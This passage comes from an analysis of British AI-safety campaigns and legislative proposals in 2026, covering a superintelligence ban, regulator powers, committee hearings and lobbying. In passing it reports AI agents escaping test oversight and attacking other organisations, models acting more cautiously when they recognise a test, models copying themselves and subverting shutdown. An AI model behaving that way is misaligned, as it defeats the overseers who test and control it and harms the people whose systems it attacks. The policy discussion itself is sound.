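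The letter shows how many of ControlAI's supporters would go as far as a ban, which the statement did not. By May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed the statement. If the letter had about 75 signatories and all of them had also signed the statement, about four in five of the statement's supporters accepted the larger request. The proportion is lower if some of the letter's signatories were new. Either way, a large part of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster backed a ban as well as regulation, and García Martínez's plan to ask for the smaller commitment first seems to have worked.

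The signatories are still a small part of Parliament, about one member in twenty. Signing was also fairly low-risk, because everyone involved could see that the bill would fail. A politician could endorse the principle of a ban without defending, or even reading, the clause that provides for a life sentence for AI researchers. The former ministers give the letter some authority, since they have seen how governments weigh security risks, but they no longer have to answer for the consequences.

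The second request had better prospects. The signatories wanted Burnham to build "a coalition of the willing", which usually means countries that act without waiting for everyone else. The G20, by contrast, normally acts by consensus. If the United States or China rejected a ban, a coalition could carry on, but without many of the frontier companies. Its influence would then depend largely on whether the Netherlands and Taiwan joined, because of their place in the chip supply chain.

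Burnham has since made the G20, the forum the signatories suggested, the centre of his AI policy. The signatories wanted superintelligence prohibited, but none of his four principles would do that.

### Definitions based on ability

Ministers had been raising doubts about the definition well before Sobel introduced his bill. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the government had to take the possibility seriously, according to Parallel Parliament. The following month, the government said in answer to a question in the Lords that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, according to the text reproduced by Westminster Brief. The objection is that lawmakers cannot fairly imprison people for making something the law cannot define.

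The most obvious definition of superintelligence compares an AI system's abilities with those of people. On 23 September, US senator Bernie Sanders and congressman Greg Casar introduced their own bill to ban superintelligence. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

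The first half of that definition does not make clear which people a system must outperform. Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills AISI tested, can attack computer networks in ways that very few people could. Mythos and its competitors probably qualify already if a system must beat an average adult at most written tasks, but Mythos probably does not if it must beat the best specialist in every field. Two honest expert witnesses could therefore give a court opposite answers about the same system.

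A definition of this kind can also cover the wrong systems. A program that diagnosed illness better than any doctor but did nothing else would not threaten the government. ControlAI's strategy document used such a definition, but its draft bill sensibly leaves intelligence out of the definition.

### Definitions based on conduct and power

Another approach is to look at what a system does, as Sobel's new clause 12 did when it referred to systems that could escape human oversight and upend international stability. That wording would not have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee's letter to Narayan sent four days before Sobel's speech, described several agents that had got past the limits of a test. They had escaped oversight, and one had attacked another company, but they had not upended international stability.

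Conduct is easier to prove than intelligence, because investigators can examine the records of an attack. For the most dangerous systems, that proof would come too late. The September bill addresses this by covering what a system "can" do, whether or not it has done it. But testers cannot have an AI system attack the army to find out whether it would win. AISI can test a model's hacking in a simulation and estimate what it might achieve elsewhere. That estimate would depend partly on the strength of the defences, so the same model might count as a superintelligence one year but not the next, after the government had improved its security.

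The draft is also unclear about how much of the state a system must be able to defeat. It lists the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services "and" the police. Mythos falls far short of the definition if a system must be able to overcome all four. But if one is enough, a model that could disable a police force's computers and hide its tracks might count as able to "circumvent" the police, and current models may not be far from that. A court would probably require all four, since criminal law usually gives the accused the benefit of the doubt, but Parliament could settle the matter by adding a few words.

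According to Sanders's office, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, the American bill would outlaw systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments or have "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The third criterion is much easier to meet than the other two, and some of the models in Apollo Research's 2024 experiments might already have met it.

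### Definitions based on computing power

Computing power is the only one of these measures expressed as a number. Another American bill, S.2938, applies to "advanced" AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations), according to CongressDocket. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. A developer can calculate the total before training begins, and an inspector can check it against the records of whoever supplied the chips.

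Anthropic has not said how much computing power it used for Mythos, but the leading models of 2026 have almost certainly passed the threshold, as have some less dangerous ones. The threshold measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do, and it goes out of date as engineers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. S.2938 defines superintelligence separately from this threshold, based on long-term autonomy and superhuman performance, which again raises the difficulty of deciding which humans to compare it with.

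ControlAI's draft provides for monitoring computing power but sets no limit on it. This avoids an arbitrary number but leaves the draft without a simple way to exempt small developers.

### Banning the steps towards superintelligence

Supporters of a ban can reply that the law does not need a perfect definition of superintelligence if it controls the steps that lead to it. Sanders wants penalties like those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and nuclear law works in roughly this way. Inspectors measure how far a country has enriched its uranium rather than waiting for it to assemble a bomb. The four skills and automated research are the equivalent of enriched uranium in ControlAI's draft, and testers can already measure at least some of them.

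One weakness of the comparison is that physicists know how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, whereas AI researchers do not know how good at hacking or earning money a system must be before people lose control of it. Supporters can reply that this uncertainty is why a cautious country would set the limit low. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, made a similar argument in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, which backed the call to halt the work until scientists agree that it can be done safely. ControlAI's draft is stricter because it contains no procedure for lifting the ban, so if scientists did reach a consensus, Parliament would have to pass another Act.

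A low limit can ban AI that is already in use, a problem that Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) identified in the American bill. The bill bans any system with even one of six warning signs, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When its sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would outlaw products that companies were already using.

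This criticism applies less to the British draft. It would not forbid anyone to own, sell or use an existing model that fell short of superintelligence. Mythos could stay in use in Britain, although the home secretary could restrict it in an emergency. But a company in Britain could not train a successor to be better at hacking on its own. The bill would be closer to a freeze on certain abilities than to a ban on current AI. It would still affect ordinary work at Google DeepMind, because a model that gets better at writing software often gets better at breaking into it.

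Automated research is harder to judge. Reason reported that METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mainly because the company was using AI in its own research. The draft forbids such research only when the AI influences the research's goals or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. For the four dangerous skills, the draft specifies that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count. It does not repeat this for research, so a laboratory might be able to stay within the law by having someone hurriedly sign off each important stage.

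Supporters can also point out that the law often relies on standards that change with expert knowledge. Doctors and architects must use reasonable skill and care, and Pinsent Masons notes that a British legal taskforce expects the meaning of that phrase to evolve as AI spreads. ControlAI's draft likewise leaves experts to decide whether an improvement in a skill is "material". Such standards work well for deciding who should pay compensation, but much less well for an offence that carries a life sentence, because people should be able to find out beforehand whether what they are doing is a crime.

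Parliament could make the draft fairer by combining two of the measures. The law would cover only developers above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt the shop in Leeds. Published tests of hacking and the other skills, with pass marks that ministers could update, would then set limits on what those developers could build. Neither measure defines superintelligence, so ControlAI and Sobel would have to defend the result as a law about today's frontier models, which is harder than asking MPs to oppose a machine that does not yet exist.

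## Select committees' proposal for a regulator that can stop a model

Parliament could also let companies build more powerful models but give a public body the power to stop them, an option between Sobel's ban and the voluntary testing that ministers prefer. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, recommended this in *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It asked for an AI safety and security bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand evidence from developers, pause the training of a model and block its release.

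Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats. The Labour majority makes the report more awkward for ministers to reject. The proposal is much closer to Labour's 2024 promise than Sobel's bill was. It goes further than the short bill ministers shelved, which did not set out what would happen if a model did badly in a test, as far as anyone reported.

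### The hearing of 13 October

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard three panels in one afternoon, according to its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The first consisted of Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both worked at OpenAI; the AI researcher Aengus Lynch; and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI.

Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" and that companies were building ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them, according to *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026). He had resigned because he no longer believed OpenAI would behave responsibly. He also said he had felt pressure to tone down his public comments, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described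 resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous".

Both men left OpenAI in 2024, and Adler acknowledged that the culture might have changed since then. MPs also could not check their claims about unpublished research, because a committee cannot search a company's files. A regulator with the power to demand evidence could have asked OpenAI for the documents.

The second panel consisted of Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta. The committee had published possible questions three weeks earlier in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). One was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model was powerful enough to need independent testing. Another was whether they would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour, a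 model copying itself without permission and signs that human control was failing.

Byrne said afterwards that the hearing had revealed "disarray among the tech giants" over what rules were needed. If the companies disagree, a voluntary standard can only be as strict as the least willing of them will accept, and the others risk losing business by doing more. The last panel consisted of officials, including AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. Byrne said in the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), that senior officials had admitted the government had still not decided "how or when it will act". Six days later ministers tabled their clause on the AI models that essential services use.

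### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee begins its case with economic growth. It cites estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. The higher figure would be worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. The committee argues that Britain will get these benefits only if people trust AI, and that AI agents have damaged that trust by breaking out of tests and getting into government systems. Narayan had accepted the need for trust in February, when he told another committee that Britain would capture the opportunity only if people adopted AI "with trust", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The business committee also hopes that British firms can sell AI testing and certification abroad.

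It found ten gaps in the rules. Put plainly, Britain has:

1. no definition of the harms that matter or of how much risk is acceptable;
2. no legal power to get access to a model;
3. no independent check on what companies say about safety;
4. too few controls on how companies train models, contain them and use them internally before release;
5. no requirement for evidence that a model is safe before release;
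6. no duty to report incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. inadequate rules on who pays when AI causes harm;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

Several of these had appeared in earlier proposals. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked for incident reporting, and PauseAI UK had asked for liability. The fourth gap is less familiar, and it matters more as companies use AI to build AI. A law that applied only when a company released a model would not cover a model that its developer kept for its own research.

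The first gap will be the hardest to fill. An inspector cannot fail a model without a standard to judge it by, and the Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

The committee did not think a regulator would be enough by itself, so it also proposed a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. British employers already have a general duty to keep their workers safe as far as is reasonably practicable. With a general duty, Parliament doesn't have to predict every danger. Developers could fairly complain that they would not know in advance what the duty required, so the regulator would have to publish guidance and keep it current.

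### Why the regulator would not be AISI

Many earlier proposals gave the job to AISI. In an early briefing for politicians, ControlAI proposed making it an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. Sobel suggested in LabourList that it could enforce a ban on superintelligence. According to the PoliticsHome article, "everyone involved" knew that AISI needed a statutory footing and regulatory powers.

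The committee wants to protect and strengthen AISI, which depends on companies' cooperation and on attracting talented staff. It would leave enforcement to another body, much as aviation separates crash investigation from regulation. The new body would also need experts, and few people can judge a frontier model. Recruiting them from AISI would weaken the institute the committee wants to protect, while relying on AISI's tests would still require enough expertise to question them.

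The regulator would also have to recruit from the industry it regulated, and government and the industry are already close. Lord Booth-Smith, who spoke for Anthropic at the hearing, was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government set up AISI. In September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, complained in a letter published by the House of Commons that Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser on AI, was taking a senior lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". A regulator that could cost a company billions by delaying a model would need strict rules on what its staff could own and where they could work next.

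### One model from training to release

Suppose a company starts training a frontier model at a London laboratory after the regulator has opened. The details below are invented, since a bill would have to settle them, but the powers are those the committee wants.

Two months into training a model, engineers might find that it can break into banking software without help and that it behaves more cautiously when it can tell it is being tested. Today the company could continue training and decide for itself whether to tell AISI. Under the committee's proposals it would have to report the discovery. The regulator could demand the test results and pause training while AISI's experts checked whether the model could get out of the laboratory. Training could resume if the company moved it to isolated computers. A pause would leave thousands of expensive chips idle, so the law should set a deadline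 for the regulator's decision and let the company appeal.

When training ends, the company wants the model to help design its successor. The model has no customers yet, but the controls on internal use would already apply. The regulator might let the model write code but forbid it from starting new training runs without an engineer's approval.

The company then applies to release the model. It submits evidence that the safeguards almost always block requests for help with biological weapons, but AISI's testers get past them in an afternoon. The committee was worried about this kind of disagreement because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own assessment differs from the government's. At present the company could release the model despite AISI's findings, but the proposed regulator could refuse permission until the safeguards worked.

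An engineer may know that the company left a failed test out of its evidence. Existing law protects British workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, but a reasonable belief may be hard to show when the danger is a small chance of a very large disaster. Stronger protection would make it safer for the engineer to tell the regulator, which might never find the missing test on its own.

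After the company improves the safeguards, the regulator approves the model for use on the company's own servers. It refuses to let the company publish the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The company can switch off its own servers if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall copies of the weights from other people's computers.

The proposal works well for a laboratory in London, but the regulator would have much less power over models trained abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. Companies would also have a reason to train their models outside Britain. This is a strong argument for agreeing similar rules with other countries, and the committee asked for evidence on how Britain could secure an international convention during its G20 presidency.

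### The human rights committee's case for an AI law

Two months earlier, on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had also asked for an AI bill and a new regulator, for largely different reasons. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry that began in July 2025 and included ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Alex Sobel chairs the committee, which has six MPs and six peers. It agreed the report the day after he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, but the report's summary does not mention superintelligence.

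It is mostly about harm that AI already does. The committee had heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for disciplinary action without good cause, and scan people's faces in public without their consent. People often do not know that an AI system has affected a decision about them. If they find out, they may still not be able to learn why it produced the result, which makes it hard to complain.

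The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects to developers passing liability to their customers. For example, a warehouse company might buy software that wrongly marks older workers as slow. The company cannot see how the software works, but the contract may make it responsible for the result. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which in this case is the software's developer.

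Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations. They include due diligence duties for developers and the organisations that use their systems, and a ban on AI that tries to infer people's emotions. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the new body would be the main place to raise concerns about AI. It would write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and impose sanctions.

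### Where the two laws would differ

Both committees found that AISI has no statutory power and that no regulator can block an unsafe model before release. Both want a regulator set up by law, duties on developers and better redress for people harmed. If a company wanted to sell a general-purpose model to hospitals, either committee's proposed law would probably require it to check for serious dangers first and could penalise it for failing to.

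| | Business committee | Human rights committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Cyberattacks, misuse and loss of control | Discrimination, privacy and lack of redress |
| AI covered | Mainly frontier models | All kinds, with stricter rules for riskier uses |
| Before release | Safety evidence, independent checks and a power to stop the model | Due diligence by developers and prior approval for high-risk activities |
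| What would be illegal | Misusing models to cause harm | The most dangerous uses of AI |

A small contractor might build a program for profiling prisoners that runs on a laptop. The business committee's regulator would have little reason to examine it because it would be nowhere near the frontier, but the human rights committee would treat it as a priority. By contrast, a frontier model that never leaves its developer's laboratory makes no decisions about members of the public, so a law organised around risky uses might have little effect on it, even if the model were helping to build a much more dangerous successor.

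Parliament could cover both frontier AI and the harm done by existing systems in one bill with one regulator. More MPs would have a reason to support it, and companies would have one body to deal with. But a regulator that took complaints from the public could receive thousands about recruitment software and benefit decisions, and its staff might have little time left to work on preventing a rare catastrophe. A broad bill would also be easier to delay, as campaigners found in 2025 when ministers added copyright to the promised AI bill. Starting with frontier developers would be safer, provided ministers did not treat this as a reason to neglect the people existing systems already harm.

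### Whether anyone could license superintelligence

Giving a regulator the power to approve models implies that some models should be approved. ControlAI accepts this for advanced AI in general, but does not accept that any superintelligence should be approved.

Supporters of a regulator reply that if no company can show that its superintelligence is safe, the regulator would refuse every application, which would have the same effect as a ban. If scientists later learned how to control such a system, the regulator could approve it without waiting for another Act. Meanwhile, it could act against less capable models that are dangerous in other ways, and Parliament would not have to put a perfect definition of superintelligence into criminal law. A ban would need inspectors anyway, to find illegal projects.

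Supporters of a ban doubt that the regulator would keep refusing approval. The next model might be only slightly more capable than one it had already approved, and by then the developer would have spent billions of pounds on it and ministers would be hoping for growth. Each approval would make the next refusal harder to justify. They also distrust the evidence from tests, because a model that can recognise a test may pass it whether or not it is safe. The danger might also come during training, before the developer applied for approval, and the power to pause training helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

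This reflects a disagreement about whether superintelligence can be controlled. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has argued in his published work that people will never be able to control it reliably. In his view, the controls would have to prevent every disastrous mistake for as long as the system ran, and people could not fully check the reasoning of something far more intelligent than they are. If he is right, licensing superintelligence would always be a mistake. Others think control is an engineering problem that has not been solved yet, in which case a permanent ban would give up the benefits of a system that might one day be safe. Kokotajlo's evidence does not settle the matter, because his complaint about the risks companies accept supports an outside regulator, while his claim that they do not know how to control their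 models supports halting the work until they do.

Even with a set limit on acceptable risk, a regulator's decision would depend on which estimate of the danger it believed, and no test can yet show which is right. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year as about the most that an industry should impose on a member of the public. PauseAI UK's letter to Google cited researchers who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. Spread evenly over 20 years, a 10% chance is about 0.5% a year, or 50 times that limit. A regulator that accepted this estimate would have to refuse a licence, but it could grant one if it thought the danger was a thousand times smaller.

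Given that uncertainty, the sensible starting point is to refuse to license superintelligence, and Parliament could write that refusal into the law that creates the regulator. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 did something similar. It set up an authority to license research on human embryos but forbade it to let anyone keep an embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. An AI regulator could likewise license frontier models up to a limit that only Parliament could raise. The two sides would then argue about where to set the limit and who could move it, which would still be difficult to settle because nobody has found a measure of AI as clear as a number of days.

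### The government's replies

The government had until 14 November, two months, to respond to the human rights committee. It does not appear to have published a reply by 6 December. Its reply to the business committee is due by 18 January 2027. The current session opened in May 2026, so a bill in the next session would probably arrive in mid-2027, and the regulator could hardly start work before 2028.

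Ministers' earlier answers suggest they will resist at least part of the proposal. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief, but a regulator would have to act earlier to pause a model in training.

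Byrne wrote on 30 November that Andy Burnham had taken up many of the report's principles that day. But none of Burnham's four principles would let anyone stop a model, and six days later Jonathan Reynolds rejected even compulsory testing.

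## What the campaigns changed

By 6 December 2026 none of the three organisations had won the law it wanted. They may still have influenced what MPs proposed, what select committees recommended, what ministers added to the cyber bill and how Burnham talked about AI. Credit for these changes is hard to assign because most of them came in the autumn of 2026, soon after AI agents attacked other organisations' computers and Britain changed its prime minister.

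### ControlAI compared with eight other campaigns

In their 2026 assessment, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns that differed in method, size and period. For each, they recorded how many people had signed up, how long that took and roughly how many staff worked on Parliament.

| Campaign and starting year | Aim | Supporters counted | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
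|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | The Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5½ years | 1–2 |
| The Big Ask (2005) | A law to cut greenhouse gas emissions | 412 MPs | 3½ years | 10–20 |
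| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Broad environmental principles | 80, down from over 130 | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Opposition to net zero policies | About 50 | About 3 years | Up to 2, informally |
| Results UK (1986) | International development | Over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge (2025) | Palestinian rights | 1,152 councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 |
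| Greenpeace's Climate Vote (2023) | Votes for climate policy | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown |

On these figures, ControlAI recruited about 94 politicians a year, or 31 for each staff member who worked on Parliament. The paper ranks it among the fastest and most efficient campaigns in recent British politics and recommends giving it more money.

The paper is hardly neutral. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI supplied much of the data about itself and had the chance to comment on a draft. The paper's figures for the other campaigns are useful, but several of its choices favour ControlAI.

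The most important difference between the campaigns' totals is which politicians they count. ControlAI's 125 supporters include peers and members of the devolved legislatures, whereas the People's Pledge figure covers only MPs. ControlAI signed up about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour also averaged 35 MPs a year, and the People's Pledge averaged 87. ControlAI recruited peers much faster than Zero Hour, at about 35 a year compared with ten.

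The efficiency ranking is shaky too. Zero Hour gained about 45 MPs and peers a year with one or two staff, or between 22 and 45 per staff member, so it may have been more efficient than ControlAI. The ranking also spreads the Big Ask's 412 signatures over the three and a half years the campaign took to get an Act. Those MPs had signed an early day motion, which MPs use to show support and the House almost never debates. Such motions lapse at the end of the session, so all 412 must have signed within about 18 months. That is roughly 275 a year, nearly three times ControlAI's rate, although the Big Ask had far more staff.

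The campaigns also asked for very different things. Signing an early day motion commits an MP to little. The paper rates the commitment ControlAI and Zero Hour ask for as equally "high". But Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill, while ControlAI's statement repeats a promise from Labour's manifesto. It would be fairer to compare Zero Hour with the September 2026 letter to Burnham, whose 70 or so signatories backed a bill.

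Some of the eight campaigns are poor comparators for recruiting parliamentarians because their figures measure something else. Greenpeace counted voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign counted councillors, and Results UK counts people who joined informal parliamentary groups on a subject. The comparison includes only well-known and relatively successful campaigns, so it sets ControlAI a high standard and cannot show how often campaigns collect plenty of signatures and then fail.

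ControlAI did well at gaining supporters on an unfamiliar subject. Before it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, was known to have signed a public statement about extinction from AI. But the number of signatures is a poor predictor of results. Zero Hour had twice as many supporters as ControlAI but did not secure an Act, while the People's Pledge had fewer than either and helped to bring about a referendum.

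### What the Big Ask had

The Big Ask, a campaign for a UK climate law, is the precedent AI campaigners would most like to repeat. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the campaign's coalition. The government put a climate bill in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. As lgonza and the co-author point out, no country had passed a binding national climate law before, so Parliament can be persuaded to legislate before other countries do.

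The 412 MPs who signed the motion made up 64% of the House. Labour held about 355 of the 646 seats, so at least 120 of the signatories must have been Labour MPs, even if every other MP signed. ControlAI had 25 Labour MPs on its list in May 2026. A prime minister can ignore 25 backbenchers without much risk, but not a majority of the House.

Competition between parties also helped the climate bill. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, publicly backed a bill to show that his party had changed, and Labour then had to worry that its main opponent would look greener. No leader of a large party has started a similar contest over a frontier AI law. Ed Davey has questioned Burnham about AI, but only one Liberal Democrat MP was on ControlAI's list in May.

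The AI campaigns have also generated much less public pressure than the Big Ask did. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent only about 10,000 emails to politicians. Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari have endorsed the group, but it lacks the support of established organisations with local branches that could send an MP a letter from every ward in the constituency. The three AI organisations also don't want the same law, whereas the groups behind the Big Ask had agreed on one.

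Climate change was also easier to legislate on than AI. Most scientists agreed about the cause, and a government could measure emissions in tonnes and set a target for reducing them. Experts still disagree about the main risks of AI and how likely they are. The Climate Change Act left most of the hard decisions to later governments, whereas an AI testing law might affect companies and relations with Washington within months.

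### At least 530 meetings with ministers

lgonza and the co-author also looked at who was lobbying the government. Of the 530 or more ministerial meetings about AI that they counted with the industry and its supporters, 314 took place at the technology department, or about five a week. ControlAI had none there.

They calculate that industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1 at that department. Their figures are slightly inconsistent. Industry had 314 of the 350 meetings, which leaves 36 for everyone else, but elsewhere they put that number at 28, which would make the ratio about 11 to 1. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than all the non-industry voices combined on either count.

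The 530 meetings are not comparable with ControlAI's 160 or so meetings with politicians. ControlAI's figure comes from its own records and covers mainly backbenchers, who, unlike ministers, do not have to publish their meetings with outside organisations. Companies certainly lobby backbenchers too, but nobody knows how often.

The numbers show that ministers heard about AI mostly from people with a commercial interest in it. They do not prove that lobbying delayed the promised bill, because some of the meetings may have had nothing to do with regulation. The count is also a poor measure of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's contact with government, because the centre deals largely with officials, and most of their meetings are not published.

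### A crowded autumn

The campaigners' main actions in 2026 happened around the same time as several events that would have worried ministers anyway, which makes it harder to judge what the campaigns caused.

| Date in 2026 | Campaigns and their supporters | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| March–June | MPs table and debate new clause 12, the shutdown power | AISI tests Anthropic's Mythos |
| July | Berger and Sobel press for action on superintelligence | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; Burnham takes office |
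| September | Sobel's bill; the letter to Burnham; a shutdown amendment in the Lords | Anthropic withholds a model from AISI; a researcher resigns from Anthropic with a warning; company heads call for a slowdown |
| October | PauseAI UK signs up new supporters | Reports of agents attacking government bodies abroad; ministers table their own AI clause |
| November | PauseAI UK marches to Downing Street | Cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions; AISI writes to Burnham |

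The researcher was Jacob Coxon, who said that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Breese, pressure to legislate built up in the weeks before 8 October, and Coxon's resignation made superintelligence widely known. Breese also pointed to reports that AI agents from American companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026) reported that by 14 September the industry itself was asking for restraint.

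The campaigns had told politicians for nearly two years that such events might happen. That probably helped some MPs see more quickly why the events mattered, but this kind of effect leaves almost no evidence.

### Motions and bills

The campaigns' influence is clearest in what their supporters did in Parliament. ControlAI helped Sobel draft new clause 12, wrote the text published for his bill, and produced the September letter itself. Without the campaign, somebody might have proposed an emergency power over data centres, but probably not one that required ministers to report on "superintelligent AI" every six months.

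ControlAI's part in the two Lords debates of January 2026 is less certain, because lgonza and the co-author, who credit it with them, relied partly on what its staff told them. Peers such as Lord Clement-Jones had been raising AI in the House for years and would surely have found other occasions to do so. ControlAI more likely influenced the subject of those debates than the peers' interest in AI.

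PauseAI UK says it proposed and helped to organise the Commons debate on AI safety of 10 December 2025. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed secured the debate and co-sponsored new clause 12 three months later. His involvement in both is consistent with PauseAI UK's account but does not confirm it. The minister's reply, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, soon turned to growth zones and computing power for British researchers, so the debate gave MPs a chance to speak but did not change the government's position.

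None of these efforts changed the law, but they made the government state its position on superintelligence. According to Breese, Narayan said at Labour's conference in September that Britain had already effectively banned it, because the country lacked the data centres and energy to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid training, and a company can buy licences. Narayan's claim is still a small sign of the campaign's reach, because a minister who thought superintelligence was a fringe concern would have had no reason to say he had dealt with it.

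### The committees' recommendations

There is much less evidence that the campaigns led the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to recommend a regulator. The committee announced 11 witnesses for its 13 October hearing, and none came from the three organisations.

When it announced the inquiry, the committee also gave its own reasons, citing "fresh whistleblower testimony, safety expert resignations" and warnings from security chiefs. It had been planning a hearing for some weeks. Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, reported on 16 September that Parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence. Byrne wrote to Narayan about regulation the same day, and Narayan (2026) mentioned in his reply that Byrne intended to hold a hearing on trust and AI security. Coxon was not on the list of witnesses announced for October.

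Byrne's letter came five days after the one from ControlAI's supporters, which may have encouraged him, but it also came within days of Coxon's warning and the companies' calls for a slowdown. An earlier letter from Dame Chi Onwurah is better evidence of what worried MPs. On 4 September, before Sobel had introduced his bill, she asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient in light of the attack on Hugging Face. She also asked whether companies had to report such incidents, and she did not mention a campaign.

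The one personal connection was Chris Bloore, a Labour member of the business committee who had co-sponsored new clause 12. He was one of 11 members, and the committee did not recommend the kind of ban that Sobel and ControlAI wanted. The first evidence of danger in its report is a warning it attributes to the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, about people who want to use AI for attacks and biological weapons.

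Several of its recommendations resemble the campaigns' requests, particularly those on incident reporting and liability. By then, though, the European Union already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Two groups that study the same problem often suggest the same solution, so the resemblance is weak evidence that one copied the other.

ControlAI doesn't seem to have influenced the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report through Sobel, who chairs the committee. The inquiry began more than a year before he introduced his bill. The report's summary also doesn't mention superintelligence, though one would expect it to if ControlAI had influenced the report through him.

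### The government's clause in the cyber bill

The government's October 2026 clause is the closest thing to a change in the law. The campaigns had been asking ministers to include AI in this bill since January, when PauseAI UK sent draft amendments to the committee examining it.

Ministers resisted for most of the year. On 20 May a minister was asked whether the government would change the bill to deal with weaknesses that AI could exploit. The minister praised AISI's work on Mythos, noted that the bill already covered data centres and promised only to "keep that under review", according to Westminster Brief. In June Baroness Lloyd defended the bill on the grounds that it did not single out particular technologies.

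By then ControlAI already had more than 120 supporters, and its published total hardly changed over the summer. If signatures alone had been enough to change the government's mind, they should have done so in the spring. Something that happened between June and October probably prompted the change.

Two events may have prompted the power to inspect and test models that British services depend on. One is the series of attacks by AI agents, since a bill about protecting essential services from hackers was an obvious place to respond. The other is AISI's loss of early access to American models in September. Ministers had relied on voluntary testing and learned that a decision in San Francisco or Washington could end it. A power to inspect and test the models would be a natural response to that problem.

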